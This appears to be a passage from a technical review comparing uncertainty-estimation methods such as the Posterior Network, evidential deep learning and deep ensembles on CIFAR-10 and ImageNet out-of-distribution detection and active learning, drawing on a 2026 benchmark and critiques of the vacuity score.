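In the benchmark from their 2026 paper on the probly library, Hofman and colleagues gave every method the same encoder, which removed the largest unfairness in these comparisons. The encoder was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They generally took each method's settings from its original paper and averaged results over three runs.

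For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD score averages results on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images show objects similar to those in the 1,000 training classes, and the far-OOD images show textures, plants and animals.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
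| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.256 | 0.220 | not reported | not reported |

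The better encoder helped the Posterior Network considerably. Its AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.837, compared with 0.769 in Carlotti and colleagues' tests, while the deep ensemble's score hardly changed. The ensemble's lead shrank from 0.138 to 0.064, so roughly half of the original gap probably came from the encoder and other differences in training.

The Posterior Network did worse than an ordinary network with the same encoder. It ranked 18th of 27 models on the CIFAR-10 benchmark's near-OOD test and 17th on its far-OOD test. Evidential deep learning, which doesn't estimate density, did slightly better on near-OOD inputs and about as well on far-OOD inputs.

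Density estimates can still work well on CIFAR-10, where deep deterministic uncertainty, the source of DAEDL's per-class Gaussians, matched the deep ensemble. It fits the Gaussians directly to the trained network's features, whereas the Posterior Network first compresses the features to six dimensions and trains its encoder and flows together. Compression and joint training can both contribute to feature collapse, so either could explain the Posterior Network's lower score.

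On ImageNet, the Posterior Network's scores were close to chance and the lowest in both tests. Its latent space had only 16 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The flat prior is also much stronger with so many classes, because it counts as 1,000 observations. If the other classes have no evidence, one class needs evidence of 998 to reach a probability of one half. With only about 1,281 training images per class, this requires a density of about 0.78 at the input's latent point, whereas a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions peaks at 4 × 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian cluster could reach 0.78 at its centre if it were about 2.5 times narrower in every direction, which adds to the pressure on the encoder to pack each class tightly. The benchmark reports only one latent size for ImageNet, so it does not show whether a larger one would help.

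The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 0.220 on CIFAR-10 is stranger. It means that a randomly chosen OOD image got a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image 78% of the time, whereas an uninformative density would score about 0.5. The flow may have assigned its highest densities to regions where OOD images land, as can happen near the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. A reversed score in the software would give the same result. The model was also much worse than the others at detecting its own errors, which suggests that its training went wrong. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence about the design.

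Hofman and colleagues also found that rankings depend on the measure of uncertainty. For a dropout network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 89.8 when they measured disagreement between samples by entropy. With the same trained networks and test images, it fell to 63.3 when they used a measure that considers only the most likely class and is zero whenever all samples agree on that class. Similarly, an ensemble in the original Posterior Network tests gained more than 20 points from a different score.

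### Do these tests measure epistemic uncertainty?

The formula for vacuity can inflate a detection score when the in-distribution and OOD inputs have different numbers of classes, as McNamara (2026) warns in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, with two options for familiar questions and five for unfamiliar ones. If every question gets total evidence of 10, the vacuity is 2/12 = 0.17 for the familiar questions and 5/15 = 0.33 for the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, although the evidence is the same for both.

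The image tests above avoid this problem because each classifier has a fixed number of classes. Within one classifier, vacuity and α₀ rank inputs in opposite orders, so they give the same AUROC. Vacuity values from different classifiers are not comparable. For example, total evidence of 1,000 gives a vacuity of 0.01 with ten classes and 0.5 with 1,000 classes.

Paplhám and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that OOD detection is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, and the benchmark results support this. In an OOD test, the right answer for each image depends only on which dataset it came from, not on how much the prediction could change with more data. If a rare class has only ten training examples, a model should be uncertain about new images of that class. An OOD test counts this uncertainty as an error because the images come from the training distribution.

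A model can also do well on an OOD test without representing epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling only divides an ordinary network's scores by a constant before the softmax, so it still gives a single set of class probabilities. In the probly benchmark, its AUROC on ImageNet was 0.788 for near-OOD and 0.803 for far-OOD images, well above both evidential methods.

Active learning is a test closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The Posterior Network's accuracy averaged 79.5% over the rounds with images chosen by vacuity. An ordinary network averaged 79.4% with randomly chosen images, and a deep ensemble averaged 84.3% with images chosen by its own epistemic uncertainty.

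The Posterior Network did worse than an ordinary network with random choices on two tabular datasets. It scored 88.0% against 93.4% on handwritten letters and 39.0% against 87.5% on synthetic data.

These averages depend on both which examples were chosen and how good the classifier was. Much of the ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-10 came from better classification, since it did well even with randomly chosen images. The Posterior Network's low scores on the tables may likewise reflect a classifier that learns poorly from few labels, which would also make its evidence a poor guide to what to label next.
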